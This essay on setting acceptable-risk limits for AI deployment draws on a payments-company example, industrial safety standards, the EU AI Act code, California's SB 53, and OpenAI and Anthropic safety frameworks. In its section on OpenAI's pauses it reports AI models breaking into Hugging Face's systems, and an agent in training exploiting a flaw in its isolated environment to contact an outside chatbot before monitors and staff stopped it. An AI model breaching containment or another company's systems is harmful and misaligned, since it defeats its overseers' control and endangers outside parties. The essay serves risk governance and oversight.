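Other industries have had to decide how much risk to accept. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Americans' risk from all other accidents was roughly 1 in 2,000 a year, so the goal is a risk of at most about 1 in 2 million a year. Nobody can measure such a small risk directly, so regulators also use targets that engineers can calculate, such as severe damage to a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation.

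The goal compares a new risk with the risks people already face. The payments company could do the same, and might find that its limit of one long halt in 1,000 years is too strict. If engineers working by hand would cause a long halt once in 100 years, an agent that causes one in 200 years would halve the risk, and waiting for an agent that meets the limit would leave the banks exposed to the higher risk in the meantime. But the company knows little about how risky its engineers are. They have not halted all 40 banks in nine years, and by the rule of three that record is consistent with a halt as often as every three years. The company needs to estimate their risk as carefully as the agent's before using it to justify a looser limit.

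British safety law requires employers to reduce risks even below the limit, "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard usually called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, the courts have let employers skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive, the regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in nearly all circumstances. Below about 1 in a million, it generally asks for nothing more, so ALARP matters most between those levels.

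This law doesn't cover late wages, but the company could use the same test. With both safeguards, the expected cost of long halts is £60,000 a year. Another safeguard that halved this would save £30,000 a year. The company should still buy it for £40,000 a year, because that is only slightly more than the benefit, but could reasonably refuse to pay £1 million.

A single limit covers only one outcome, so safety engineers often use a curve that allows fewer events as severity rises. The Health and Safety Executive has suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people at one site should happen less than once in 5,000 years. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants allows ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and 100 or more once in 10 million, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be 100 times as rare. A curve like that reflects a judgement that one disaster is worse than many small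 accidents with the same total number of deaths.

The payments company's curve might have two points:

| Loss of at least | Limit | Now | Faster recovery only | Both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30 million | Once in 100 years | Once in 50 | Once in 50 | Once in 250 |
| £300 million | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 200 | Once in 1,000 | Once in 5,000 |

*All figures are illustrative.*

Faster recovery alone just meets the limit for long halts, but shorter halts remain as frequent as before. The board would have missed this if it had looked only at the bottom row.

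### Very small chances of enormous harm

These methods work when someone can estimate the probability of harm at least roughly. People disagree much more about what to do when that probability is tiny but the harm would be enormous.

One approach is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. This treats large and small harms consistently and counts benefits. The main objection is that a tiny probability can dominate the calculation. Suppose someone claims that a deployment has a 1-in-a-billion chance each year of ending humanity. At £2 million a life, eight billion lives come to £16 quadrillion, so the expected loss is £16 million a year, which might be enough to stop the project. If the chance is 1 in a trillion, the expected loss is £16,000 a year and hardly matters. No evidence could distinguish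 between the two probabilities. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imagined unarmed mugger who promises such a vast reward that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the victim's wallet. Defenders of expected value reply that ignoring all small probabilities is also dangerous, because many small risks can add up to a large one.

Fixed limits are easy to audit, and they avoid the mugging because a risk below the limit doesn't stop a project, however bad the outcome. But they don't account for benefits, and their effect depends on what counts as one deployment. If ten payments companies each run an agent that meets a limit of once in 1,000 years, the country can expect a long halt about once a century. A company could also split one agent into five and give each the full allowance.

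The precautionary principle is meant for cases where nobody can estimate the probability well. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require whoever wants to act to prove that the action is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version, applied consistently, forbids everything, because inaction has risks too. The payments company, for example, can't prove that relying on either its agent or exhausted engineers is safe.

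For most deployments, combining three approaches seems best. The payments company can use expected value for losses it could pay for, a fixed limit for losses that would ruin it or fall on people who never agreed to the risk, and precaution for irreversible harm. This combination doesn't settle what to do about human extinction, where any fixed limit would be a guess.

### What the law requires, and of whom

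The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. A provider can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, the relevant part of which is the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way.

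Three of the code's commitments follow the same order as a tail-risk assessment. Under Commitment 2, a provider identifies systemic risks and writes scenarios for each. Under Commitment 3, it analyses those risks by gathering outside information, testing the model, modelling the risk, estimating the probability and severity of harm, and monitoring the model after release. Under Commitment 4, it decides whether the risks are acceptable and proceeds only if they are. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

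Commitment 4 also requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that someone evades or switches off. Anthropic, for example, went eleven months without biological classifiers on some of its platforms.

However, the code leaves the limit to each provider, which defines its own risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do, and justifies the point at which it would stop. A provider's estimate of the risk can be a single word such as "moderate". Two providers could therefore both comply while accepting very different risks, and an outsider might not be able to tell.

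California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed behavior, such as the model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

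Those figures describe how bad an outcome must be for the law to apply. They are not an acceptance limit, because the law sets no maximum probability for such outcomes. It mainly requires large developers to publish a framework for managing these risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Both sets of rules cover very few companies. The EU presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The chairs who drafted the chapter say they assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, and they warned that the threshold could take in hundreds of models within a few years. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

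The payments company doesn't train such a model, so neither applies to it. Its AI provider probably has to comply with both, but a £300 million halt that began with an honest mistake is too small to count under SB 53 and isn't on its list of incidents. Financial rules such as DORA require many firms like this one to have exit plans, but they don't say how rare a halt must be. Most organisations that deploy AI will have to set their own limits.

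### OpenAI's framework and its pauses

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to both laws. The framework defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, based on what a model can do. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it. To leave a safety margin, OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out.

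The framework gives no probability threshold for "acceptable" risk. It also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which OpenAI thinks is better handled by monitoring after release. The EU code lists manipulation among the risks that need measurable tiers, so the framework seems to fall short of the code here unless OpenAI has given the EU a fuller version.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework requires safeguards during development when a model reaches the "Critical" level, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

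That rule became relevant in August 2026. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and early tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy next. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence of good behaviour. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

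A second pause followed within weeks. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes an agent in training that found a flaw in its isolated environment on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. Late that month it also abandoned a planned release, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (Otago Daily Times, 2026).

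OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but detection and the cut-off took up little of those two and a half hours. Most of the time passed after a person had started looking. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause a job if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If that rule covered this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. The payments company should time how long its engineers take to decide to stop the agent, and let the engineer on duty stop it without asking anyone.

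OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI would like these to become full safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes three stages: research, use by staff, and release. A model moves to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release.

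日本時事新聞 explains that the safeguards differ by stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Once staff use the model outside isolation, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's own code, so its behaviour matters much more. Like isolation, the four-bank login limit in the payments company's restricted launch works even if the agent behaves badly.

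The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop work for safety reasons and withstand the consequences. They are weaker evidence that preset limits are effective, because both pauses came after a model had escaped.

### Anthropic and the risk that others create

When governments first took up this subject, they expected developers to promise to pause. The UK government's 2023 *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the safeguards for a threshold weren't ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature that developers' policies share.

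Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and removed it in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

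The argument depends on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the risk that remains after a developer's safeguards. Marginal risk is what the developer adds to the risk that other developers would create anyway. Suppose that models from four developers create a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and a fifth developer's similar model raises it to 2.1%. The fifth developer can say that it adds only 0.1 percentage points. But if the five models are interchangeable, each of the other four can make the same claim, and none of the five developers has a reason to reduce the 2.1%.

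The payments company's comparison of its agent with its engineers is easier to defend than a comparison of a new model with a competitor's. The engineers' mistakes mostly stop when the agent takes over the work, so the agent's risk replaces theirs, whereas people can still use the competitor's model after the new one is released.

If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which must describe competitors' safeguards and what Anthropic has done to warn the public. For models able to automate or greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over all its competitors, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. It would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

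In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund object that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would also have warned the world in a way that a report can't. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without copying the reports, they say, and Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

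They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The old promise was never as firm as many people believed, because an escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

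That last problem arises with any hard limit, including the payments company's. A manager who can't launch if the estimated risk is once in 900 years has a strong reason to produce an estimate of once in 1,100. The solution is to keep the limit and have someone other than the manager make the estimate.

OpenAI's pauses show that a company can pause briefly without waiting for everyone else. They don't refute Anthropic's argument, because stopping for two weeks is very different from stopping indefinitely while competitors continue. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. That claim looked less convincing by October, when Anthropic suspended live internet access for its own internal evaluations.

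### What should reopen the assessment

A decision to deploy depends on conditions that can change, so the company should record which changes would undo it. The EU code requires model providers to state the conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold, and to update their report to the EU's AI Office if one of these occurs. Other triggers for an update include new abilities or tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss with the model or a similar one, and better tests that cast doubt on the old results. If the provider is making the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also report on its most capable models every six months unless little has changed.

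Anthropic's policy has a similar trigger for models that only its staff use. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that such a model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those the company has already analysed publicly.

These updates don't automatically reach a customer, so the payments company should put a duty to notify it in the provider's contract. Its own list can connect each event to the figure that the event puts in doubt and to a restriction that applies at once:

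| Event | Figure in doubt | Until the company reassesses |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model | Harmful changes, 1 in 10,000 | The agent only proposes changes |
| The agent gets a new tool or permission | Changes that reach shared systems, 2% | The new access stays off |
| The new check moves to the agent's model or data feed | Harmful changes that get through, 2% | Engineers review every change |
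| A recovery drill takes over a day, or a key engineer leaves | Halts that last over a day, 5% | No changes on paydays |
| A bank gives up its other route for payments | Cost of a long halt, £300 million | That bank's settings go back to engineers |
| The provider reports a serious incident with a similar model | Possibly all of them | The agent works for four banks only |

*All details are illustrative.*

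The company should set a separate trigger for near misses because it can't wait for long halts to show that its estimate is wrong. With both safeguards in place and the agent working for all 40 banks, the tree predicts that a harmful change will get past the checks about once in five years. If the tree is right, there is an 18% chance of at least one such change in a given year, so a single case is a reason to review the estimate but could easily be bad luck. The chance of two or more in a year is under 2%. After a second case within a year, the company should put the agent back on four banks and rebuild the estimate, even if neither change delayed a payment.
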